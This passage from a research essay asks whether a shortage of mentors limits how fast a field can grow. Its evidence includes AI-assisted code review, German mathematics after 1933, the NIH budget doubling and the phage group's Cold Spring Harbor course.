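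By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Some of the increase may have had other causes. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. They regard even this as closer to an upper bound than to a typical result, because the company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

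The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although that is a crude test of quality.

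Review clearly became scarce at this company, but the study does not show whether it replaced training as the scarce task for senior people, because He and colleagues did not measure training. They also point out that pull-request counts miss mentoring. Review and training overlap, as the retailer's reviews showed. If reviewers stop writing comments, junior developers lose one of the ways they learn.

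A rough calculation suggests that reviewers were still teaching each developer about as much as before, though they examined a much smaller share of the code. In early 2025, a developer with 21.2 pull requests a month received written comments on about 8 of them. In April 2026, a developer with 44.3 received comments on about 9. People who can judge code well ran short of time, and they need that skill for both reviewing and teaching.

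Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in a sample of open-source projects, 79 per cent of merged pull requests written with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a much smaller change across 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People there reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests written without AI, and the rate for those written with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active users may account for it.

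AI could also increase the amount of code a team gives up when a senior developer spends an hour teaching. A study by He and colleagues found that senior developers' output rose by about 42 per cent on average after they adopted AI tools, with no clear difference between their gain and that of less senior engineers. Whether the lost code matters depends on whether anyone would have had time to check it.

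### From one team to a whole field

Brooks described a short-run dip in the output of one team with a deadline. A research field also has to take experienced people off their own work to train newcomers, but it can avoid much of the communication by dividing into separate teams. One team of 50 people contains 1,225 pairs, whereas ten teams of five contain 100 pairs within teams, plus 45 between teams if one person from each keeps in touch with a counterpart in every other team.

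A field also seldom has a release date, so it has more time to recover the work lost to training. As an invented example, suppose a newcomer takes up half of an experienced researcher's time for a year and contributes nothing, then needs no more help and does 80 per cent as much useful work as the experienced researcher. The field recovers its loss about seven and a half months into the second year, so recruiting such people is worthwhile unless the work has to be finished within about 19 months. People who think their field has only a few years in which to be useful, as some in AI safety do, should therefore expect a version of Brooks's law to apply near the end of that period, but not at the beginning.

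When a trained worker leaves a firm for another in the same field, the firm loses their skills but the field keeps them. At the retailer, engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs while the offices were closed. Losing people gives a firm less reason to train them, so funders who care about the whole field may have good reason to pay for training that no single employer would. The retailer also shifted towards hiring older workers during the closures, which resembles lateral entry, but hiring experienced people helps a field only if they come from outside it.

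But dividing a field into more teams requires more people who can lead them. In a software company, it may be enough for newcomers to learn to do useful work, because somebody else has decided what to build. A new research team needs a mentor to choose its problems, so the field's long-run growth still depends on how long newcomers take to become mentors. Brooks had no reason to consider this, since his project already had a manager and a specification, and he asked only how soon the team could finish it.

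## German mathematics after 1933 and the effect of supervisors on students

It can take decades to see whether a new researcher does good work and goes on to train others. Even then it is hard to say what the mentor contributed, because promising students seek out the best universities. In *Quality Matters*, Fabian Waldinger (2010) examined everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Of those from the ten best departments, 25 per cent later became full professors, compared with 12 per cent of those from other departments. The best departments may have taught their students better, or they may have attracted better students.

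Waldinger could separate these explanations because the Nazi government dismissed almost a fifth of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, for reasons unrelated to how well their students were doing. He could therefore treat the dismissals as a natural experiment, an event that, like an experimenter, changes conditions in some places but not others.

### A sudden loss of professors

On 7 April 1933 the new government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most professors. By Waldinger's count, 41 of the 224 mathematics professors (18 per cent) had lost their posts by the end of 1934. He counts everyone with the right to lecture as a professor, and the 41 include a few people who were exempt at first but resigned. Those who lost their posts were younger on average than those who stayed, and much more influential. They produced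 47 per cent of the professors' published work when Waldinger weights each paper by how often others later cited it.

Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. In 1934 the Nazi education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing at Göttingen, and Hilbert answered that there was "really none any more".

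Most of the dismissed professors left Germany at once, so they could not go on supervising informally. Universities took years to replace them, partly because the German states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension.

Waldinger compared the change in students' results after 1933 in departments that had lost professors with the change in departments that had not. This comparison is not affected by anything that influenced all German universities equally, such as a national quota on student numbers. It works only if the two groups of departments were following the same trend before 1933, and Waldinger reports several checks that they were.

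Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often, on average, others cited its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932. This average could rise when a department lost professors. The technical university at Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, and its average rose because the three had been cited less than the four who stayed. Cases like this let him estimate the effect on students of having worse professors separately from the effect of having fewer.

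### What became of the students

A department's average quality had a large effect on how well its students did. The table gives the results for all 690 students and shows how much better students did when that average was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread).

| Outcome | All students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
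| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any mathematics papers cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

If the effect is the same in both directions, a fall of one standard deviation would roughly halve the share of students who became full professors. In the earlier doctoral example, that would nearly double the doubling time. But German universities had a limited number of chairs. If fewer Göttingen graduates got one, graduates of other departments probably got more, and the number of future mentors may hardly have changed. The effects on publication and citations are better evidence that students became weaker researchers.

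It is less clear how good professors helped. They may have taught research taste, or given their students better contacts and letters of recommendation. Part of the effect could also come from where students chose to study. Students often changed universities, and if the best ones avoided Göttingen after 1933, its students' results would have fallen even if the teaching had stayed the same. Waldinger controlled for the father's occupation in some of his estimates, and found that leaving out Jewish students did not change his results, but neither check measures students' ability.

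In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the dismissals to study the science professors who kept their jobs. Their productivity depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their departments. He concludes that local colleagues matter much more to young researchers, who do not yet have a professional network outside their department. This fits the idea that newcomers learn through personal contact, and suggests that researchers need this contact most at the start of their careers.

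### More students for each professor

The results on quality show that it matters who teaches, but the mentor-scarcity claim also depends on how many students each mentor has. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger said his research ruled out that the harm came merely from having fewer professors and therefore more students for each of them. Quality therefore mattered in its own right. The number of students per professor may also have mattered, but German mathematics was a poor case for detecting that effect.

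Waldinger's student-to-faculty ratio counts all the mathematics students in a department, but only about 8 per cent of mathematics students took a doctorate. Most became schoolteachers. A high ratio is therefore a better sign of crowded lectures than of supervisors with too many doctoral students.

Doctoral students were scarce. The 690 in the study graduated over 16 years, or about 43 a year, and a thesis took around three years, so roughly 130 people were writing one at any time. Germany had 224 mathematics professors, 117 of whom held chairs. Göttingen's seven remaining professors would have had 2.4 times as many students each if enrolment had stayed the same, but student numbers in Germany had been falling since 1931. Few of the professors who stayed can have had close to the four trainees per mentor that the doctoral example assumes.

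The study also covers only people who completed a doctorate, so it leaves out students who gave up because nobody could supervise them. Those students would be the clearest evidence for the strong form of the claim.

Waldinger told Times Higher Education that governments should concentrate doctoral training in large programmes at a few high-quality universities, which runs against the usual advice to keep groups small. His recommendation follows if quality matters a great deal and numbers matter little, but his evidence is much stronger on quality than on numbers.

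### How long the loss lasted

The dismissals reduced research output for longer than the wartime bombing of universities did, according to *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016). Losing 10 per cent of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output was still lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect did not last.

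Money can rebuild a laboratory within a few years, and the comparison suggests that replacing good scientists is much harder. However, training may not be the main reason. Losing star scientists was especially harmful, which *Bombs, Brains, and Science* attributes to their role in attracting other successful scientists. Good people who avoid a weakened university usually go to another one, and many dismissed mathematicians continued their work abroad. Richard Courant, for example, founded a mathematics institute at New York University after leaving Göttingen. A lasting loss in one place is therefore weak evidence that a whole field would take as long to recover.

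### Large and small research groups

German mathematics provides little evidence about crowding because it had so few doctoral students. The largest study of supervisors with many students is a preprint by Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. It uses records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, taken from a publication database and a website where users enter who trained whom.

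Xing and colleagues defined a student's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years before or after the student's graduation. For each year, they called the largest quarter of groups big and the smallest quarter small. They counted a student as having survived in academia if the student trained at least one person in the following 25 years. This is close to measuring whether a trainee becomes a mentor, which is what matters for a field's growth, but it counts someone who publishes for decades without supervising anyone as a dropout. When they defined survival by publications instead, they found much the same pattern.

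In the 1990s, the survival rate of students from big groups was 30 to 40 per cent lower than that of students from small groups. But the students from big groups who survived received more citations and trained more people. Among physicists and chemists who graduated between 1990 and 1995, students from small groups were more likely to become mentors, while students from big groups were more likely to train more than five people.

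Xing and colleagues suspect that busy mentors have too little time for each student. In big groups, students who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, but small groups showed no noticeable difference. Students of mentors who published a lot were also less likely to survive. These results are consistent with scarce attention, but they could also arise if mentors gave their time to the students who already looked most promising.

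Selection could explain much of the rest. Students choose their groups, and those who join a big one may differ in their plans as well as their ability. A large chemistry group might attract more people who intend to work in industry. Xing and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing students with similar early publication records and similar mentors, and students from big groups still had lower survival. But they could match students only on what the databases record, which does not include career plans. A student's early publications are also partly the mentor's work, so matching on them may remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

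The success of students from big groups who go on to supervise is even harder to interpret. Suppose two groups have equally able students, but 60 per cent of the small group and 40 per cent of the big group go on to supervise. If the ablest students are the ones who continue, those from the big group will be better on average even if their mentor taught them nothing extra.

The records may exaggerate the gap. Because users supply the data, a famous mentor's entry may list nearly every former student, including those who left research, while an obscure mentor may appear only because one successful student added them. Small groups would then have misleadingly high survival rates. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing, and expect their controls for publications and citations to reduce the problem.

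Better evidence would come from mentors whose groups grew for reasons unrelated to their students. The mathematicians' genealogy records discussed earlier do not identify such mentors either.

### Chinese students in American mathematics departments

One such outside change came when China opened to the world in 1978 and its students began to enter American doctoral programmes. The new students were more likely to work with professors of Chinese heritage, so *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China* (Borjas, Doran and Shen, 2017) studies the effect on professors by comparing these advisers with similar colleagues who had less access to the students.

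According to *Ethnic Complementarities in Academic Collaborations*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Chinese-American professors went from publishing 1.5 papers a year to 1.7. Working with students evidently did not reduce their own research, since they published more papers alone as well as with co-authors. The summary suggests that the students stimulated them to take up new lines of work. Other professors supervised fewer non-Chinese students than before, and their output fell from 1.4 papers a year to 1.3.

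By contrast, the experienced software engineers at the online retailer wrote less code when they sat with their teams. A doctoral student in mathematics may help an adviser enough during the doctorate to make up for some of the time spent on supervision, in which case supervising takes less away from the adviser's work than the hours spent on it would imply. But Chinese-American professors supervised only slightly more students than before. The mix of students changed more than the number, so the professors' gain may reflect talented students who suited them well. It is weak evidence of what would happen if an adviser's group doubled.

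The study is also weaker evidence that supervising capacity is fixed than it first appears. In an earlier working paper, Borjas and colleagues reported that the gains of Chinese-American advisers almost exactly matched the losses of the others. They attributed the losses to the roughly fixed size of doctoral programmes, in which Chinese students took places that would otherwise have gone to Americans. In another draft, they wrote only that fixed programme size may have played a part, and the abstract of the published article does not mention it.

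An influx of good applicants did little for growth because the number of places stayed the same. Universities set that number, and they may have limited it because their professors had no more time, but a limited budget for stipends would have had the same result. Since non-Chinese advisers had fewer students than before, at least some professors probably had room for more. The newcomers also published at about the same rate as the Americans in their cohort, and their work was of similar quality, so replacing Americans with newcomers added little research in the next generation.

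### How much stretching costs

None of these studies found a group size beyond which additional students stopped becoming researchers. In the fields that Xing and colleagues studied, the number of trainees and the number who survived rose greatly in the second half of the twentieth century, although the survival rate fell from the 1970s. A shortage of posts for new scientists would also lower that rate, however much time their mentors had.

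Even on the pessimistic assumption that stretched mentors cause the whole difference in survival between small and big groups, a group with 40 per cent lower survival needs to be only 1.67 times as large to produce the same number of future mentors. The largest quarter of groups were almost certainly more than 1.67 times the size of the smallest quarter. In the doctoral example, doubling the trainees per mentor shortens the doubling time from 8.9 years to between 7.1 and 7.9, even when the share who become mentors falls by 30 to 40 per cent. If the share had not fallen, the doubling time would be 5.7 years, so crowding removes more than a third of the benefit.

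The disadvantage of training in a big group may be even smaller in chemistry. Chemists from big groups went on to train more people on average than chemists from small groups, even when the average includes those who dropped out. In physics and neuroscience, researchers from big groups trained fewer people by the same measure.

This evidence favours the weak form of the mentor-scarcity claim, at least for the group sizes that universities have tried. It does not rule out a limit for mentors who take on far more beginners at once. The calculation also omits the harm to students who drop out, some of whom leave after years of work.

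To train more people, a field can give its best mentors larger groups or ask less accomplished researchers to supervise too. Waldinger's figures imply that moving to a department one standard deviation worse cuts a student's chance of becoming a full professor by about half. Xing and colleagues associate big groups with a smaller fall in survival, of 30 to 40 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different outcomes in different fields, but it suggests that a field could lose more by lowering its standard for mentors than by giving good mentors more students.

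## The doubling of the US biomedical research budget, 1998 to 2003

This case involves a sudden rise in funding, rather than the sudden loss of mentors seen in Germany. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. If a shortage of mentors had been holding the field back, this money should have paid for little extra research, or for more scientists with worse training.

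Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, estimate that the budget rose by 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. The rapid growth ended abruptly, with an increase of 3 per cent in 2004 and none in 2007. Costs kept rising, so by 2007 the budget bought 10.9 per cent less than at its peak.

Freeman and Van Reenen write that this fall undid much of the increase, but by their figures the 2007 budget could still buy almost 50% more than the 1998 budget. The fall looks worse when compared with steady growth. According to *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2012), officials at FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, calculated in 2006 that NIH would soon have no more money than if its budget had kept growing at its historic rate.

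### Where the money went

NIH spent the money on more and larger grants. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998. The number of new awards rose by 47 per cent, and the average grant grew by 23 per cent after inflation. Together, these increases account for nearly all the growth in the budget. Applications rose by 43 per cent, so the share that succeeded stayed at about 30 per cent.

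In a biomedical laboratory, a senior scientist called the principal investigator wins the grants, while doctoral students and postdocs (people with doctorates in temporary research jobs) do most of the hands-on work. Doctoral admissions rose by 23 per cent in five years. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18 per cent and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences by 13 per cent. Many of the additional postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of those foreign-born postdocs had earned their doctorates outside the United States, so part of the growth came from people who joined US research after training elsewhere.

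Universities also put up new buildings, partly with borrowed money, and expected future grants to cover the cost. A passage quoted in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012) says that many of the new staff held "soft-money" positions, which last only as long as grants pay for them. NIH's *Biomedical Research Workforce Working Group Report* (2012) concluded that such positions had encouraged universities to expand their space without making further long-term commitments to faculty.

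### After the budget stopped growing

The R01 is the main NIH grant for individual scientists, and a young researcher often needs one to run a laboratory. Freeman and Van Reenen reproduce NIH's figures for R01s and equivalent grants. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people never funded before | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
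| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people funded before | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Share of awards going to first-time winners | 24% | 23% | 23% |

The doubling raised the number of first-time awards by only 11 per cent, and by 2006 the number was 10 per cent lower than before the doubling began. But newcomers' share of awards hardly changed. That share had been 37 per cent in 1980, so most of its decline came before the doubling. Gomez Diaz and colleagues cite a much steeper fall in the share of winners who were early-career scientists, from 23 per cent in 1998 to 15 per cent in 2005. Those numbers are so close to first-time applicants' success rates in the same years that somebody may have confused the two.

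Success rates fell much further than the budget did. One reason, given by Gomez Diaz and colleagues, is that an NIH grant typically runs for about four years, so most of each year's budget is already committed. For example, a hypothetical budget of $100 million that pays only for four-year grants, a quarter of which end each year, would reach $201 million after growing by 15 per cent a year for five years. In the fifth year, $66 million would be free for new grants. If the budget then stayed at $201 million, only $42 million would be free in the sixth year, leaving new applicants with 36 per cent less to compete for. The actual fall in awards was less steep, partly because NIH also trimmed existing grants.

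The other reason is that scientists submitted more applications as their chances got worse. Winners of new grants needed an average of 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The success rate for all research project grants, a wider category than the R01, fell from 31 per cent in 1998 to 18 per cent in 2011.

Scientists were also waiting longer for their first R01. The average age of a new recipient was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen regard this as a long-run trend that the doubling did not cause, though the extra money did not reverse it either. The National Academies' *The Next Generation of Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences Researchers* (2018) still listed the growing wait for independence as a main concern, because it might be driving talented people out. The longer wait could also slow a field's growth considerably. In the earlier doctoral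 example, adding the 7.7-year rise from 1970 to 2005 to the time to mentor raises the doubling time from 8.9 years to nearly 13. This overstates the effect, because many people supervise before they win an R01.

### Adjustment costs

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that expanding a field quickly and then stopping is wasteful because of adjustment costs, which come from changing size rather than from running at a given size. A growing laboratory has to hire people, buy equipment and interrupt work already under way. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs rise faster than the growth, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. In many economic models, the cost rises with the square of the year's growth, so spreading the same growth over ten years instead of five quarters the annual cost and halves the total.

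They also borrow a model that economists use to explain why business investment swings so widely. The number of researchers this year, K(t), is the number of newcomers, I(t), plus everyone from last year who has not left:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) · K(t − 1)

Here δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. Suppose a field of 100,000 researchers loses 5 per cent a year and grows to 150,000 in five years, a net gain of 10,000 a year. It needs 15,000 newcomers in the first year and 17,000 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 7,500 a year to replace those who leave. Demand for newcomers falls by more than half even though the field does not shrink, and people who began a doctorate during the growth finish it after the growth has stopped. If the same growth takes ten years, demand at the end falls by 39 per cent, from 12,250 to 7,500.

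This is a good explanation of why young researchers suffered most. It is weaker evidence of how much the doubling wasted, because Freeman and Van Reenen did not estimate adjustment costs at NIH and relied on studies that found them to be substantial for research in general. Slow growth also postpones research, so fast growth is easier to justify, despite its drawbacks, when a field's results are needed soon.

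Gomez Diaz and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the doubling. The simulated budget grows by about 8 per cent a year and overtakes the actual budget shortly after 2009. The field has fewer researchers, but they spend less time on applications, so the total hours of research are about the same. Much of this depends on the assumption that the doubling used up political support for NIH and so caused the lean years that followed, which is plausible but hard to test.

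In another run they kept the doubling but halved the share of students that a typical grant supported while it lasted. Success rates later improved somewhat, but the field did less research because it had fewer researchers. A funder who limits the number of trainees to protect their careers therefore gives up some research.

### Grants for younger scientists

Freeman and Van Reenen would give a grant to a younger scientist over an equally good older one. They cautiously suggest that younger scientists may be more creative. The prospect of independence at 35 instead of 43 should also attract more people to science. Their most original reason is that scientists learn from doing a research project. The same grant yields more when it goes to someone with 20 or more working years left, who can use that knowledge for longer than someone close to retirement.

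Their case is stronger in a field that is short of mentors, although they do not mention supervision here. Someone who becomes independent earlier can train others sooner and for longer. But the argument applies only between equally competent applicants, and a young scientist's competence is harder to judge.

### Money that goes into pay

A larger research budget can also raise pay instead of producing more research. Most research spending is pay, Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, and when the number of scientists cannot rise quickly, employers with more government money bid against one another for the same people. Using survey data on earnings, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates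 that ignore this may overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50 per cent, which would mean that about a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in research is just higher pay. Firms with no government contracts also have to pay more, so they do less research of their own.

Goolsbee published before the doubling, and his result probably applies less to biomedical trainees than to defence engineers. American laboratories could recruit postdocs worldwide, so they had less need to raise pay. Junior faculty did not end up well paid either. According to NIH's 2012 report, biomedical assistant professors at public research universities started at about $68,000 on average in 2011, slightly less than chemists and far below the $100,000 or more that economists received.

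His argument fits established investigators better. Universities that wanted to expand quickly could not train more such investigators in five years, so they had to hire them from one another. If a field is short of mentors, a sudden rise in funding may first raise their pay.

### What the doubling produced

There is little evidence that the doubling produced more science. In *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, the biophysicist Frederick Sachs complained that the extra funds had "left no clear scientific record". Freeman and Van Reenen cite his observation that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing after 1999 at much the same rate as before. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though the difference was larger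 for younger scientists. But this comparison is weak evidence about the strongest proposals, and some of the losers presumably found money elsewhere.

None of this shows that the money was wasted, because papers take years to appear and counting them misses any gain in quality. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument published in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen accept that it is hard to know whether a slower rise in the budget would have produced more.

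Hur and colleagues treated the doubling as a natural experiment on postdocs. They used a national survey of people with doctorates to compare biomedical postdocs in 1995 with those in 2001 and 2003, and subtracted the change among postdocs in other fields over the same years. Biomedical postdocs had spent about six months longer in their current job than they otherwise would have, but had not published significantly more papers each. Hur and colleagues suggest that postdocs used the money to wait for a permanent job, and that supervisors were glad to keep people they had already trained.

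Permanent residents from abroad did better, with about 44 per cent more papers each and no significant increase in time as a postdoc. The sample included only 492 of them, so this result is less certain than the one for postdocs as a whole. The study also counts papers from the previous five years, some of which predate the extra money, and it probably leaves out many postdocs who earned their doctorates abroad.

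The most favourable account comes from AAU (2011), an association of research universities whose members received much of the money. It told NIH that the period had brought extraordinary productivity and developed incredible talent. Better evidence of benefit concerns NIH research in general rather than the doubling. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, reports that about a quarter of important drugs had late-stage contributions from NIH funding, and that nearly all drugs have at least an indirect link to publicly funded research. He adds that nobody knows how crucial those links were.

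Responding to a proposal to double the budget again, Sampat calls the effects of the first doubling "mixed, at best". He thinks it did little to fix faults in the grant system, such as cautious reviewers and a bias against new investigators, and may have made them worse. He would prefer gradual growth and experiments on how NIH chooses what to fund.

### What ran short

Two of the four limits set out at the start, posts and money, explain most of what happened. Laboratories had no trouble taking in students and postdocs, but there were few permanent jobs for them afterwards. In the 1970s, about three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s to get academic research positions. The 2012 NIH report found that the share of biomedical PhDs in tenured or tenure-track posts had fallen from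 about 34 per cent in 1993 to 26 per cent. Physicists had faced a similar shortage of jobs around 1970.

Peer review also came under strain. Reviewers had more applications to read while writing more of their own. Applicants increasingly had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by perhaps a year.

Some evidence suggests that mentoring suffered too. NIH pays for trainees either through training awards, whose programmes it reviews, or through a supervisor's research grant. The number of training awards stayed roughly constant, so the growth in trainees came through research grants. According to the 2012 report, nobody had a way to review the training that students received on those grants. By then, two to four trainees worked on research grants for every one with a training award. Earlier NIH studies had found that people with training awards finished their doctorates sooner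 and had more successful careers. Students compete for these awards, so part of that difference may be because stronger students won them.

Supervisors also had less time. Gomez Diaz and colleagues quote an infectious disease researcher who told a Senate panel in 2007 that applying for grants took about 60 per cent of his time, up from 30. FASEB's *Sustaining Discovery* (2015) reports that less than 60 per cent of the time faculty spend on federal biological and biomedical grants goes to active research. This shortage of time came from competition for grants rather than from trainees, and it was worst after the budget had stopped growing. The squeeze also reduced the number of mentors in NIH's own laboratories, which lost 9 per cent of their principal investigators.

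The number of postdocs per mentor rose only modestly during the doubling. It rose by about 4 per cent if we count senior faculty as mentors, since their number grew by 13 per cent, or by up to 18 per cent if we count principal investigators, whose number barely changed. In the twelve years before, the ratio of postdocs to tenured faculty in the life sciences had risen by 43 per cent. Hur and colleagues' results also make a large fall in trainees' output unlikely. Their central estimate is a 9 per cent rise in papers per postdoc, with a margin of error from a fall of about 3 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent. However, this doesn't rule out some loss of research taste, because a postdoc can publish steadily without learning to choose good problems.

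The doubling was a weak test of whether a shortage of mentors limits growth. The budget grew by two thirds in real terms, but the numbers of postdocs and new doctoral students grew by only about 3 to 4 per cent a year. In the earlier doctoral example, a field limited only by its supply of mentors could grow by 8 per cent a year. American biomedicine, a mature field with thousands of people able to supervise, never approached the growth rate at which mentors might have become scarce.

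### Fewer new grants in 2025

New grants became scarce again in 2025, this time without a fall in total grant spending. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) shows spending on grants almost unchanged at $35.3 billion, while new and renewed research project grants fell from 10,265 to 8,161. Applications rose by 13 per cent. The success rate fell from 21.3 per cent in 2023 to 18.5 per cent in 2024 and 13.0 per cent in 2025.

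Part of the cause was that NIH gave more grants their full funding at the start instead of year by year. A four-year grant paid this way takes about four times as much from the first year's budget. Young scientists fared about as badly as others. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a news summary from an association of nursing leaders, says that the funding rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent for investigators within ten years of their graduate degree, and from 27 to 20 per cent for established ones. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* says that its 2025 awards cannot be compared with those of earlier years because of policy changes, including the move to upfront funding.

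NIH's figures count grants, not students or postdocs, so they do not show how many training places disappeared. Research grants support most trainees, so a drop of one fifth in new awards probably means fewer places. Once NIH has paid for projects in advance, it owes less on them in later years. The number of new awards should therefore partly recover if its budget holds, but laboratories that close in the meantime will have stopped training people.

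## The phage group and the Cold Spring Harbor course, 1945 to 1970

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Phage research had about two potential mentors in 1940, while American biomedicine had thousands when its budget doubled. Yet by the late 1950s about a hundred people were doing basic research on phages, and many of them had learned how at a short summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, New York. This growth suggests that a shortage of mentors doesn't always keep a young field small for long.

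Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist who moved into biology in the 1930s, led the field with Salvador Luria, an Italian microbiologist, and Alfred Hershey, an American bacteriologist. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1969. According to *Delbruck*, a profile in the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) magazine Engineering and Science, Delbrück and Luria met in late 1940, when they were probably the only people interested in what phages could reveal about molecular biology. The informal network that formed around them became known as the phage group.

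### Why newcomers could learn quickly

Delbrück and Luria set aside 25 years of results and started again, so a newcomer in the 1940s had very little to read. But in 1958 Delbrück wrote, in his preface to the biochemist Mark Adams's textbook *Bacteriophages* (1959), that the literature had become complex enough to deter everyone else from writing such a book.

Phages also suited the group's question of how genes copy themselves, because a phage does something similar very fast. About half an hour after one particle infects a bacterium, the bacterium bursts and releases about 200 new phage particles. Phages are also easy to count, according to a typescript from the early 1950s on Carnegie Institution of Washington letterhead. The researcher spreads bacteria over a plate of jelly, where they grow into a thin film. Each phage particle on the plate multiplies and kills the bacteria around it,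 leaving a small hole, or plaque. If a tenth of a millilitre of a sample diluted a million times produces 50 plaques, the original sample held 500 million particles per millilitre.

An experiment like this needs little equipment and gives an answer within about a day. The typescript describes one in which Delbrück and Luria wanted to see what was inside an infected bacterium before it burst. They infected bacteria with two phages at once, one that normally bursts its host after 13 minutes and one that takes 21. They expected the faster phage to break the bacteria open while the slower one was still forming. Instead, the bacteria didn't burst until 21 minutes, and only the slower phage came out, so it had somehow shut out the faster one.

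Hershey later infected bacteria with two strains of the same phage whose plaques look different, to see whether one bacterium could produce both. He had planned to sample and analyse the plaques, but those on his first plate were mottled, a mixture of the two types, so he could see immediately that it could.

Results this fast should help newcomers develop research taste, because they could make and correct dozens of choices in a summer. But researchers still needed ideas to test. In his annual report for 1950, quoted in the typescript, Hershey said he had stopped some of his phage genetics experiments "for lack of ideas".

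### The phage treaty

Until 1944 most researchers worked with phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, which made it hard to compare results between laboratories. Delbrück therefore negotiated the "phage treaty", in which the group agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), part of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Delbrück, describes the agreement. The treaty helped with training because a newcomer could repeat a published experiment with the same materials and check whether the numbers matched, without an expert present.

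The group's focus on a few questions led it to neglect lysogeny, in which a phage stays inside a bacterium without killing it and multiplies along with it. Arun (2024), in *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, a review of a recent history, reports that the group left lysogeny out because it interfered with their agenda. European bacteriologists had described it well before the war, yet Adams's textbook describes it as "rediscovered recently". Students who learned from the group which problems mattered presumably also learned to ignore lysogeny.

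### The course

Delbrück gave the first phage course in 1945 and was the main instructor for the first three years. Milislav Demerec, the laboratory's director, made the course possible. He had built his career in fruit-fly genetics but switched to bacteria and phages when he saw their potential, and he helped others do the same.

The course was for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and the properties of exponential functions. Phage work uses all of these, because researchers count particles in the millions and their numbers grow exponentially. The test probably also kept out people who would have needed the most help.

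Most students already had research training. They ranged from young postdocs to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard, who took the course in 1947. Szilard then sent others. The biologist Lark (2015) recalls in an oral history that Szilard advised him to spend a summer on the phage course or a similar one in California. Lark was eighteen and washed dishes at Cold Spring Harbor to pay his way, so at least one student was close to a beginner.

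Adams taught the course for most of its first decade, so his review of phage methods, first published in 1950 and reprinted in his textbook, gives a good idea of the techniques a student had to learn. It covers how to count phages and bacteria, measure how quickly phages attach to their hosts, isolate bacteria that resist infection, and cross two strains of phage.

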